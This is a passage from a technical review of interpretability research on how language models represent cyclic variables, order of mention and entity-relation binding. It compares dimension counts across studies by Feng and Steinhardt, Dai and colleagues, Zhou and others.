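The days of the week are the best test of whether the right shape helps, because a closed curve can pass through all seven. These are the scores for three of the models.

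| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vector (difference of means) | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Affine subspace (PCA) | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Closed curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Asking for days in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The curve performed clearly better than the PCA subspace in one model, slightly better in another, and worse in the third. If points between the days mostly act like one of the days, as Gupta and colleagues' results suggest, a cloud of points around the circle would represent the days of the week about as well as the circle.

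### Measured dimensions and their ceilings

| Variable | Values | Ceiling *K* − 1 | Measured | What the measurement is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of animal | 4 | 3 | 3 | Span of the output vectors |
| Days of the week | 7 | 6 | 2 | Plane sufficient for editing |
| Months | 12 | 11 | 2 | Plane sufficient for editing |
| Characters so far in the line | 150 | 149 | 6 | Components for 95% of variance |
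| Characters remaining | up to 40 | 39 | 2 | Components for 92% of variance |

The measurements are of different kinds. The low figures show that two dimensions carry enough of the difference between days to change the model's answer, and that six carry enough of the difference between character counts to do the same. None of the low figures is the total number of dimensions the representations span, which would probably be much closer to the ceiling.

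The comparison between days and months is the most informative because it comes close to an experiment that adds values to a variable. Going from seven values to twelve raises the maximum possible number of dimensions by five, but the circle still lies in a plane. Adding amphibians to the four kinds of animal would raise the number of dimensions from three to four, but so would adding a fifth list of random words.

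## Order of mention: one component or several

A model can learn from its training text that Tuesday follows Monday, but it has to work out each box's position in a list, or index, afresh for every list, whatever the boxes contain. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers described this index with one, two or three dimensions. They looked at different tokens, used lists of different lengths and counted dimensions in different ways, so they may have been describing much the same arrangement.

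### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Asked for Bob's city, the model should answer Bangkok. They proposed that the model gives each pair a *binding ID* and adds a vector for that ID to the activations of both members. If *k* is the index of the pair, starting from 0, then

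activation at the name = *f*(name) + *b*(*k*)

activation at the country = *g*(country) + *b*′(*k*)

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches Bob's.

Two checks supported the idea. Replacing the activations at "France" with those of another country from another text changed the answer about Alice but not the answer about Bob. Swapping the position information of the two names had almost no effect, so the model was not simply matching names to countries by position.

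Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of second countries over 500 texts and subtracted the average for first countries. The countries cancel out, which leaves *b*′(1) − *b*′(0). Adding this difference to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's should swap their IDs, so that the model answers that Alice lives in Bangkok. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B still gave the original answer.

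| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

Swapping both restores the original answers because each name again has the same ID as its country.

Two pairs give only one difference vector, so this experiment can't reveal more than one dimension. Three pairs give two difference vectors, which Feng and Steinhardt used to lay out a grid of possible IDs in a plane. They fixed one pair at a point on the grid and tried many points for the other. LLaMA 13B confused the pairs when the two points were close together and answered well when they were far apart, even at points that matched no real ID. If the model compared IDs along a single direction, it would also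 confuse points that were far apart at right angles to that direction, so the result suggests that both dimensions matter. But the experiment couldn't have revealed more than two dimensions, because the researchers searched only a plane and the differences among three values span at most two dimensions.

The vectors are fairly general. When Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs in texts with three pairs and put back vectors estimated from the same task, LLaMA 30B reached an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Accuracy fell to 0.71 with vectors from a task about coloured shapes, and to 0.47 with vectors from a task whose attributes were several tokens long. They also found a question-answering task in which the model binds differently. They later worked with Stuart Russell to develop *propositional probes*, which are meant to read whole statements from a model's activations, such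 as statements about who lives where.

### Seven boxes along one component

In 2024, Dai and colleagues found that a binding ID mostly reflects order of mention, rather than being an arbitrary tag. They used 1,000 texts with seven boxes each, and took the activation at the box's letter where it recurs in the closing question. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, most clearly at layer 8, the first PCA component arranged the boxes in the order the text introduced them. The components of the earliest and latest layers showed no such order.

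The first PCA component and the first PLS component each predicted the index almost perfectly. The PLS result is weak evidence for a single component, since a predictor for one number never needs more than one direction. The PCA result is stronger evidence because PCA doesn't use the index. Seven values can fall along a line in 2,520 orders, counting reversals as the same, and only one is the order of mention. Even so, the other components may differ between boxes. For example, the five points on a shallow bend also fall in order along their first component.

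Dai and colleagues then moved the activation along this component in equal steps. For the text that begins with coffee in Box Z, the model gave these answers to the question about Box Z.

| Steps along the component | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object with that index | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

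The third step failed, and other texts had similar repeats and omissions. Dai and colleagues explain these by the width of the range each index occupies along the component, because a step may stop short of the next range or jump over it. On average, each object's score peaked at roughly the expected number of steps. The results were similar for five other relations, such as selling and pushing, and in Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Pythia models.

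During these edits, the researchers held the second component at a fixed value chosen in advance. Since this value was the same at every step, it can't explain why the answer changed from stone to map. However, the edits set both components and so took place in a plane. The experiment does not show that changing the first component would work if the second kept its original value.

In an ordinary list, later boxes also have later token positions. Dai and colleagues used three controls to separate the two:

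- They repeated a fixed statement before some boxes, so that boxes with different indices had the same token position. The component still ordered them.
- They put filler phrases of various lengths at the start of the text. The component had a high rank correlation with the index and almost none with the length of the filler.
- They inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first box. If a step moved the model forward by a few tokens, it would land among the interjections, but the model still named the second object.

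Dai and colleagues also compared each object's value along the component with that of its box. The two values were strongly correlated, and only slightly less so when the text mentioned the objects and boxes as lying around without linking them. The component therefore seems to record order even when there is nothing to bind, and the model can then use that order for binding.

### Looking up the index

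An index is useful only if the model can get from "second" to the thing that came second. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in stories about two characters who each fill a container with a drink. In a *lookback*, the model copies the same information to two tokens. One copy, the address, sits next to content that the model may need later. The other, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs that content. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the content to the pointer's token.

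In Llama 3 70B, the tokens for characters and containers hold their indices at about layers 20 to 34. The drink's token then receives both indices, which serve as an address alongside the drink's own index. When the model processes the question, a first lookback uses the character and the container to find the index of the right drink. The final token holds this index from layer 34 to layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookback uses the index to fetch the drink.

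An intervention at the final token shows the difference between the last two stages. Suppose the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and ends with a question whose answer is coffee. A second story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so the answer to the same question is tea, the first drink. Prakash and colleagues copied the final token's activation from the second story into the first. After layer 56, the model answered "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", because the activation at those layers carried the position "first" and the model used the drink at that position in the original story.

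Prakash and colleagues also found what they describe as low-rank subspaces that worked as well as the full activation. But their stories have only two characters, two containers and two drinks, so the class means for each index can differ in only one dimension.

The same subspace can also represent the order of statements that come later in a text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used lists of boxes followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1". In CodeLlama 13B, they looked for the PCA components that carry order from the list to the answer, and separately for those that carry it from the instructions. Swapping either set redirected answers based on the list and answers based on the instructions about equally well.

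Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama handles the removal of an object differently, by marking the object itself as removed, regardless of its box. When the text put a hat in Box 3 and then gave a mistaken instruction to remove it from Box 0, the model left the hat out of Box 3 in 84 per cent of cases. A model therefore needs more than a subspace for order of mention to keep track of boxes.

### Three ways to find an answer in a long list

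Most of this work used at most seven items. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) extended the lists to 20 groups and tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The paper found that the index alone explains the models' answers only near the two ends of a list.

Their interventions separate three possible signals. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the final token's activation from the second text into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what that activation contains:

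- An index gives "jam", because Ann comes second in the second text and jam is second in the first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the *positional* mechanism.
- The name "Ann" gives "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first text. This is the *lexical* mechanism.
- A pointer to the word "pie" gives "pie", because that word also appears in the first text. This is the *reflexive* mechanism.

The reflexive pointer is different from the answer. When the researchers changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word that does not appear in the first text, copying the activation no longer produced that answer, but copying it one layer later did.

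In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the intended one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the score of group *i* as the sum of a bell curve and two spikes:

score(*i*) = *w* · *N*(*i*; *p*, σ²) + (*w*′ if *i* = *l*) + (*w*″ if *i* = *r*)

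Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals select, and *N* is a normal curve centred on *p*. Its width σ is greatest for groups in the middle of the list, and the weights *w*′ and *w*″ depend on *l* and *r*. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions scored 0.95. A rule that put all the probability on group *p* scored 0.44, and one that spread it evenly scored 0.50.

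These results come close to an experiment that adds values to a variable and measures how the dimension changes. In PCA plots, the first and last groups stood apart while the middle ones overlapped. If every position had its own equally strong direction, the middle positions should be about as distinct as the ends. Positions also became harder to tell apart with linear probes, which can use every coordinate, as lists grew from 5 to 20 groups, so the overlap is not just a result of plotting too few components.

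Copying a whole activation copies the other two signals, the name and the pointer, along with the index, so the effect of the intervention can't be attributed to order alone.

### Fact addresses

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, separates order from names by averaging over many texts. A typical text has four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat", followed by a question about one person. Zhou takes the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, and proposes that

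*h* = *c* + *a*ₚ + ε

The vector *c* depends on the text, and *a*ₚ is the *fact address* of the *p*-th fact, which is the same in every text. The error ε covers everything else. If we keep the text and ask about the second fact instead of the first, *c* stays the same, so the activation changes by *a*₂ − *a*₁, apart from the error. Zhou estimates this difference by averaging over texts and calls the result an *ordinal vector*.

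Under the formula, the change should be the same for new names and should reverse if the two facts swap places. In texts with two facts, the changes for new names had an average cosine with the ordinal vector of 0.93 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.88 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.92 in Llama 3.1 8B. After the facts swapped places, the ordinal vectors had cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85 with the original ones, respectively.

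The address encodes the position of the fact rather than that of the name. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. For questions of this kind, the activation was closer to the address for the fact's position than to the one for the name's position in at least 96 per cent of cases in all three models. The address also depends more on order than on token distance. When Zhou added filler so that order and distance corresponded to different facts, the ordinal vector selected the fact with the right order more often than the one at the right distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama.

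To test whether models use the addresses, Zhou added ordinal vectors to activations from texts with new names and foods. If the question is still about Petra, adding the vector that points from fact 1 to fact 2 should make the model name the second person's food. Four facts allow twelve such changes, and Zhou tested each model on 12,288 cases. The table shows the results of this test alongside the main geometric results.

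| Measurement | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between questions that the addresses explain | 66% | 29% | 49% |
| Intended answer after adding the ordinal vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Intended answer after adding a random vector of equal length | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% |
| Intended answer after copying in the activation for the intended question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
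| Share of changes in new texts within the three-dimensional address subspace | 69% | 33% | 52% |
| Share within the best three-dimensional subspace | 70% | 41% | 60% |
| With eight facts: share of variance in two components | 58% | 84% | 77% |
| With eight facts: last gap between addresses relative to the first | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The transfer to new texts is strong evidence that the models use something shared, but the formula leaves much unexplained. The addresses explain less than a third of the variation between questions in Gemma, and adding an ordinal vector usually fails in Llama. Gemma's addresses also explain less of the variation than Llama's but affect the answer more.

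Some of the failures may come from the name in the question. An ordinal vector averages over names, so it contains little of the lexical or reflexive signal. Adding it leaves in place any existing signals for Petra and buckwheat, which still favour the original answer. Replacing the whole activation removes them. Zhou did this with activations from other texts with different names and foods, and the models gave the food at the position given by the other text in 80.9, 72.0 and 51.3 per cent of cases. On the same prompts, adding the ordinal vector produced the intended answer in only 55.5, 44.3 and 25.8 per cent. The gap could also arise because the averages are imprecise, or because the model's record of order is not fully additive.

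The order also carries over to a different format. When Zhou moved the facts from lists into short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, the same vectors still selected the intended fact in 44.5, 42.4 and 14.0 per cent of cases. The addresses also partly predict the combined effect of changing both the person and the relation in a question.

### Three dimensions for four facts

The addresses for four facts span three dimensions, which is why Zhou describes the addresses as low-rank. But three is the maximum for four values (*K* − 1), and Zhou's plot joins the four addresses as a tetrahedron, so the three dimensions are not evidence that the facts lie on a scale.

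The experiment does show that different texts use nearly the same three dimensions, although the model could have used different directions for every set of names. When the question about a new text changes, the address subspace contains 33 to 69 per cent of the resulting change, compared with only about 0.1 per cent for a random three-dimensional subspace. In Qwen, the address subspace contains almost as much of the change as the best three dimensions chosen after seeing the new texts. In Gemma, even the best three contain only 41 per cent, so most of the change lies outside them.

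Zhou also finds that the ordinal vectors from fact 1 to fact 2 and from fact 2 to fact 3 sum to nearly the vector from fact 1 to fact 3, with cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 even when the vectors come from different texts. This confirms that the estimates are stable, but it doesn't show whether order uses one dimension or several, because the steps between any fixed points add up this way, even the corners of a tetrahedron, which span three dimensions.

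The lists of eight facts are more informative about the arrangement because they allow up to seven components. If all seven were equally strong, two of them would hold 29 per cent of the variance. The first two actually hold 58 per cent in Qwen, 77 per cent in Llama and 84 per cent in Gemma. For a given share, the participation ratio is highest when the first two components are equal and the other five are equal, so its upper limits are 4.9, 3.3 and 2.8 respectively, out of a possible 7. The addresses are clearly more compact than eight unrelated directions, but Qwen's are not close to a line or even a plane.

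The addresses form a chain in order of mention, with shorter and shorter steps. When Zhou cut the lists after two to eight facts, the early part of the chain hardly moved, so adding a fact extends the chain at its far end rather than respacing the existing addresses. In Gemma, the second, third and fourth steps were always about 0.64, 0.42 and 0.19 times as long as the first. Ordinal vectors become less reliable as the list grows. In Qwen, they selected the intended fact in 75.6 per cent of cases with four facts, 50.4 per cent with six and 33.7 per cent with eight. Across models and list lengths, facts were easier to reach when their addresses were far from their nearest neighbour, presumably because crowded addresses are easier to confuse.

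This crowding fits the overlap that Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw in the middle of long lists. But the positions at both ends of their lists were distinct, whereas Zhou's models favour the first fact strongly and the last only slightly.

All these figures depend on the layer and on the amount of training. In Gemma, the ordinal vector's success rate fell from 44.3 per cent to zero between one layer and the next, while copying in the activation for the intended question still worked 96 per cent of the time. In OLMo 2 7B after 5 billion training tokens, reversing the facts left the change in activation between two questions almost the same, with a cosine of 0.98, as if the activation recorded only the person's name. By 42 billion tokens the cosine was −0.61, so the change then depended mainly on order.

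### Why the counts differ

| Experiment | Values | Token | Ceiling | Reported dimensions | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Steinhardt | 3 | Names and attributes in the text | 2 | 2 | Plane of differences between class means |
| Dai and colleagues | 7 | Box's letter in the question | 6 | 1 | Components needed to predict the index |
| Zhou, four facts | 4 | Last token of the prompt | 3 | 3 | Span of the addresses |
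| Zhou, eight facts | 8 | Last token of the prompt | 7 | 2 | Components with 58 to 84 per cent of variance |

The way of counting could explain the whole disagreement. Suppose the class mean for box *i* is

*m*ᵢ = *i*·*u* + 2*e*ᵢ

where *i* runs from 0 to 6. All seven boxes share the direction *u*, but each also has a direction *e*ᵢ of its own, and the eight directions are at right angles to one another. PCA on these means finds a first component with 62 per cent of the variance, which puts the boxes in perfect order, and five more components with 8 per cent each.

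| Way of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Components needed to predict the index | 1 |
| Share of variance in the first two components | 69% |
| Participation ratio | 2.4 |
| Span of the class means | 6 |

A researcher who predicts the index would report one dimension, while one who measures the span would report six. Two components hold 69 per cent, which is within the range Zhou found for eight facts. The invented means are evenly spaced, unlike Zhou's addresses, but a chain with shrinking steps could give the same disagreement between the two methods.

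The control, numbering the boxes out of order, would distinguish this arrangement from a true line. But Dai and colleagues used the true order for their prediction curves, and both arrangements score near 1 with that order.

The choice of token may matter too. Dai and colleagues took their activations from the question, a few tokens before its end, while Zhou studied the state of the model after the question. Zhou's description of earlier studies as finding order in the tokens of the bound items therefore fits Feng and Steinhardt but not Dai and colleagues. In the account by Prakash and colleagues, the name in the question carries the index of the entity, which the model uses to find the right item, and the final token later carries the index of the answer. The two indices always agree when each box holds one object, but their activations may differ in geometry. Neither Dai and colleagues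 nor Zhou compared the span and the prediction curve at both tokens, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The interventions don't yet settle how many of the dimensions a model uses. By moving along one component, Dai and colleagues shifted Llama 2's answer through most of a list of seven items, while Feng and Steinhardt's grid suggests that a second direction also helps LLaMA tell pairs apart. Zhou's edits add each whole difference vector, including any part outside the main components. Projecting the vectors for eight facts onto one component, then two, then three before adding them would show when further components stop changing the answers.

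## Entity and relation indices together

When each box holds one object, a single index is enough to find the object. But a person in a story may have a birthplace, a home, a favourite city and a least favourite one, so the model needs to keep track of both the person and the relation. Dai and colleagues (2026) propose that models represent both in a small subspace laid out as a grid, with one *cell* for each combination of entity and relation, which they call *cell-based binding*.

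### Twelve cells in a plane

Each story has three entities and four relations, which gives twelve attributes. In one story, Gary was born in Austin, lives in Berlin, loves Chicago and dislikes Portland, and two other men also have four cities each. To make each story, the researchers filled a table with random names and attributes, turned it into stock sentences, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite these as a short narrative. They made 1,000 stories in each of five domains, including cities, jobs and the countries where products are made or banned.

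PLS predicted each attribute's pair of entity and relation indices from the activation at its token in layer 15 of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Berlin, for example, has the label (2, 2) because it belongs to the second person and the second relation. The fit was nearly perfect and levelled off at two to five components. In a plot of the first two components, the attributes form a rough grid, with entities in order along one direction and relations in order along another.

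One component can't be enough for these stories, because the two indices vary independently. A single direction that predicts one perfectly doesn't predict the other at all, so the average R² is at most 0.5. In a simpler set of stories, though, the first entity has only the first relation, the second has only the second, and the third has the third and fourth. The indices rise together, so a direction that gives the relation exactly also predicts the entity with an R² of 0.89. For patterns like this one, Dai and colleagues found that a single component was enough.

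The other end of the range, five, is also the maximum number of dimensions for an additive code with three entities and four relations. The match is a coincidence, because two numeric labels never need more than two directions, and any further components come from the way PLS searches.

The grid in the plot is also weak evidence, because PLS fits the plane to the labels. The plot would show a tidy grid even if the twelve cells had unrelated directions and their means spanned eleven dimensions, just as the corners of the tetrahedron can be projected onto a line in any order.

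### The relabelling test

PLS also predicted well when Dai and colleagues replaced the indices with other rising sequences. The table shows the highest R² that an evenly spaced grid would allow for each of these sequences and for one that is out of order. The first three labels in each sequence are for the three entities.

| Labels | Four relations | Three entities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
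| 1, 3, 9, 27 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 1, 4.64, 21.54, 100 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 1, 5, 30, 100 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

If every entity and every relation had an unrelated direction, all these figures would be 1, so a very high score on the rising sequences would be evidence against an evenly spaced grid. A drop from nearly 1 to between 0.82 and 0.88 would fit the grid well. The paper's description of the relabelled scores as "slightly" lower is consistent with either possibility. (A line with uneven gaps could reach 0.96 on both 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 9, 27, so even a score of 0.95 would not rule out every line.) Testing the last row, which Dai and colleagues did not try, would distinguish the two possibilities.

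The relation index has a second problem. In the paper's printed examples, every story in a domain introduces its relations in the same order. The first person's birthplace comes first, then his home, then the city he loves, then the one he dislikes. "Third relation" and "loves" therefore label the same relation, so a probe could succeed by reading the relation's meaning even if the model doesn't represent order.

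One of their own experiments suggests that the subspace they fitted carries some information about what the relations mean. They wrote stories in which some relations have similar meanings. For example, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. When they projected the jobs from these stories onto the subspace fitted to the original stories, jobs under similar relations landed close together. The entity index isn't confounded with meaning in this way, because the names change from story to story.

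### Editing the plane

To test whether the model uses the plane, Dai and colleagues spread 10,000 target points over it. They took attributes from 50 stories and asked for each with a question such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where the example about Sean indicates the relation. They avoided direct questions because the model could answer those by matching their wording to the story. For each target point, they shifted the attribute's activation in the story and recorded the model's score for that attribute. The resulting map divides into cells, each corresponding to a pair of indices. The attribute with that pair scores highest within the cell, and its score falls smoothly away from the centre.

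This is weaker evidence than a map of what the model would answer at each point, because each attribute is scored on its own question. For example, Berlin's score comes from the question about Berlin. An attribute already near the target hardly moves, while the others move a long way. If larger edits do more harm, every attribute will score highest around its own position, and cells will appear wherever the activations form a grid. This would happen even if the edits went in the wrong direction. The paper gives its step as −0.4, which in the formula as printed moves each activation away from the target, but the edits are the same size either way. A stricter test would be to swap the positions of Austin and Berlin in the plane and check whether the answers swap too, as they did when Feng and Steinhardt swapped binding IDs.

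In Qwen's maps for family and work relationships, the scores for several attributes overlap so much that the cell for the third entity and first relation is missing. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that two dimensions do not always separate all twelve attributes.

They next amplified the activations within the subspace, and accuracy fell steeply as the edit grew. As a control, they added the same coordinates along random directions, which had little or no effect. This control is fairer than a swap in a random subspace, where the edit would be tiny, but random directions are still a weak baseline.

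The steering experiments are the best evidence that the indices affect the models' answers. The steering vector is the average step from one index to the next within a five-dimensional subspace. In one story, a brush is made in China and designed in France. The question pairs a table with the country that made it, as an example of the relation to apply to the brush. Shifting the relation index at the example's country from the first relation to the second should change the answer from China to France. Across all five domains and both models, such edits lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the intended one. Shifting the entity index at the name in the question, or either index at the final token, had the same effect. The researchers averaged the relation step over different entities, so the success of these edits suggests that the step is at least similar across entities,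 as an additive code requires. But they chose the strength of the edit by a search and measured scores, not how often the answer changed.

A model's answer does not always follow an index that a probe can read. Dai and colleagues tested Tulu 2 13B on short texts that state, for instance, that a nurse is male and a CEO is female. When the text went against the stereotype, the model answered direct questions correctly only about 56 per cent of the time. A PLS probe for the entity index was right 94 per cent of the time.

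### Altered stories and new domains

In the original stories the grid could be a by-product of plain order of mention. The four attributes of the first entity come first, then those of the second, so an attribute's place in the story is 4(*i* − 1) + *j*, where *i* is its entity index and *j* its relation index. Dai and colleagues altered the stories in three ways that break this rule:

- They removed some facts about the second and third entities. Eric's favourite city may then be the second city the text gives for him, though loving is still the third relation.
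- They shuffled the order of the facts about those entities.
- They interleaved the entities, so that a story mentions where the window, the glass and the keyboard were made before it returns to the window.

A map fitted to the original stories predicted the indices in the shortened and shuffled ones with an R² of around 0.8, and maps fitted to those stories also predicted the indices in the originals. Transfer to the interleaved stories was similarly stable. The attributes evidently carry more than a running count of facts. However, the R² of 0.8 comes from fits with 15 components, not two to five, and we would also expect the result for relations if the probe were detecting meaning rather than indices.

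Transfer between domains was weaker. In a short version of the paper from March 2026, Dai and colleagues report that a map fitted to one domain usually predicts the indices in another with an R² of 0.45 to 0.8. They suggest that each domain has the same grid in a different position, and that adding a translation vector should line the grids up. Adding it improved the scores.

However, they computed a separate vector for each cell, which guarantees much of the success. Each vector is the cell's average activation in the first domain minus its average in the second, so adding it moves the second domain's mean for that cell exactly onto the first domain's, however the two domains are arranged. Suppose one domain places three entities at positions 1, 2 and 3 along a line, and another places them at 3, 1 and 2. The vectors are −2, +1 and +1, and adding them to the second domain's positions gives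 1, 2 and 3, even though the domains order the entities differently. Choosing the vector also requires knowing the activation's cell, which is what the probe is meant to find.

The appendix to Dai and colleagues' paper contains evidence of this leak. The probe sometimes did better with only the translation vector than with the untranslated activation. It did worse in other cases, such as transfer from jobs to cities. Dai and colleagues accept that the vector may contain information about the indices. Random vectors and a fitted matrix did worse than the translation, but neither received the cell's label in the same way.

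In the paper's theoretical explanation, an activation is the sum of an index part and a domain part, and the difference between two domain parts is the same for every cell. This suggests a cleaner test, which is whether a single vector works for all twelve cells. In the example with positions 3, 1, 2, that vector would be zero and would not help. The paper does not include a single vector among the alternatives it compares, so the evidence for a common grid rests mainly on the moderate scores without any translation.

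Natural text is harder still. In a collection of annotated documents, the indices were easier to predict in passages that resembled the training passages.

### When the person and the relation both change

If the code is additive, with one vector that changes the person in a question and another that changes the relation, adding both vectors should change both. Zhou tested this at the last token of the prompt, using texts with four facts. One text states, in this order, that Alice eats an apple, Alice carries a pear, Bob eats a plum and Bob carries a peach. For each starting question, Zhou estimated the average change in activation when the person changes, when the relation changes, and when both change, then added these changes to activations from new texts. The table shows how often the model gave the answer for the other person and the other relation.

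| Edit | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint change | 68.5% | 57.1% | 26.0% |
| Person change plus relation change | 43.8% | 44.0% | 18.8% |
| The same sum, scaled to the length of the joint change | 35.3% | 31.7% | 14.1% |
| Activation for the intended question | 87.9% | 90.7% | 56.7% |

The sum of the two separate changes points in roughly the same direction as the joint change, with a cosine of 0.86 to 0.89. The *interaction* is the joint change minus this sum. It is 51 to 59 per cent as long as the joint change, so it is more than a small correction. With two people and two relations, an additive code spans at most two dimensions, and the interaction adds a third.

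Zhou explains it by order of mention. If the activation points to a fact by its place in the list, with address *a*₁ for the first fact and so on, the interaction for the four facts above is

*a*₄ − *a*₃ − *a*₂ + *a*₁

For addresses evenly spaced along a line, at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the interaction is zero. If the last address is at 4 instead, the interaction is 1. Swapping the last two facts in that uneven list changes it to −3. The interaction appears because the facts are in a list with unequal gaps, so no part of the model has to represent "Bob carrying" as something special.

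Zhou fitted the addresses on some orders of the facts and used them to predict the interaction, mostly in other orders. The predicted and measured vectors had average cosines of 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46, compared with about −0.02 after scrambling the addresses. The explanation is therefore partly right, but it doesn't account for most of the interaction's direction.

Another of Zhou's experiments can be used to compare the two accounts directly. The facts are rearranged as "Alice eats the apple. Bob carries the peach. Alice carries the pear. Bob eats the plum." Eating is still the first relation and carrying the second, so the old vector for a change of relation should still work under Dai and colleagues' indexing. It should fail if the index follows order of mention, because the facts are in new positions. In Qwen, across this arrangement and one other that also introduces eating first, the old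 vector gave the intended answer in 22.6 per cent of cases, compared with 61.6 per cent for a vector chosen according to the facts' new positions. The figures for Gemma were 5.5 and 19.9 per cent. In Llama neither vector worked, and even copying in the whole activation for the intended question succeeded in only 11.8 per cent of cases.

Additivity holds better when both parts belong to the same fact. Zhou also used texts such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David. Emma loves Frank", and asked either whom someone loves or who loves someone. Each question depends on a fact and a slot within it. In Qwen, a separate address for each of the six combinations of fact and slot explained 82 per cent of the variation between questions, while a sum of a fact part and a slot part explained 77 per cent. The gap was seven percentage points in each of the other two models.

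### Sums and products

Whether a sum is enough, without an interaction, depends on how many facts one activation has to hold. An attribute's token has to hold only one, so a sum is enough there. Suppose the token for person *i* and relation *j* carries *u*ᵢ + *v*ⱼ, the question carries the same sum for the queried pair, and all the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The dot product then counts the matching indices. In a story with twelve attributes, it is 2 for the right one, 1 for the five that share only the person or only the relation, and 0 for the other six. Attention exponentiates these products to get weights. If it first multiplies them by five, the right attribute gets 97 per cent of the weight.

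*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a trained two-layer network that works this way. The network has attention but no feed-forward networks, and it solves an artificial retrieval task perfectly. At each fact, the first layer writes an address for the entity and relation, along with the content to retrieve. The second layer finds the content by matching addresses. A sum of an entity part and a relation part accounts for 99.8 per cent of the variance of the addresses, and changing an address changes which content the network retrieves.

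A sum fails when one vector has to hold several facts at once. "Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in London" and "Alice lives in London and Bob lives in Paris" contain the same four names, so adding one vector for each name gives the same total. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987), solved this with the *tensor product*. It multiplies every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other and arranges the results in a table. Let Alice be (1, 0) and Bob (0, 1), and let Paris be (1, 0) and London (0, 1). With people as rows and cities as columns, the two statements become

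| | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 |

and

| | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying a table by Alice's vector picks out her row, which is the vector for her city. One can add tables for different facts and still recover each fact as long as the vectors for the people are independent.

The dimensions of the entity and relation vectors multiply in a product code. Three entities and four relations with independent vectors need 3 × 4 = 12 coordinates. Removing the offset common to all cells leaves eleven dimensions, the same number as in an unrestricted code. The product needs fewer dimensions if the entity and relation vectors have few. If the entity is (1, *i*) and the relation is (1, *j*), the product has the coordinates 1, *i*, *j* and *ij*, of which only three vary. Dai and colleagues would also find a perfect fit and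 a regular grid with such a code. It is distinguishable only because the step from one relation to the next varies between entities.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies a case in which one activation must hold many facts. The model predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, and its activation at each move records whether each of 64 squares is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. A probe that combines a vector for the square with a vector for its state read the board with 99 per cent accuracy, and edits based on the probe changed the predicted moves almost without error. The probe used 52 dimensions for squares and two for states, or 104 in the product. This is a modest saving over the 128 needed to treat all the squares separately, and still a substantial part of the model's 512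 coordinates.

Image models show the same contrast between one vector and many. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much information a model's activations contain about which features belong to the same object. The single token that summarizes an image held less than half of this information, and most of what it held could be decoded only from products of coordinates. The tokens for the parts of the image together held almost all of the information.

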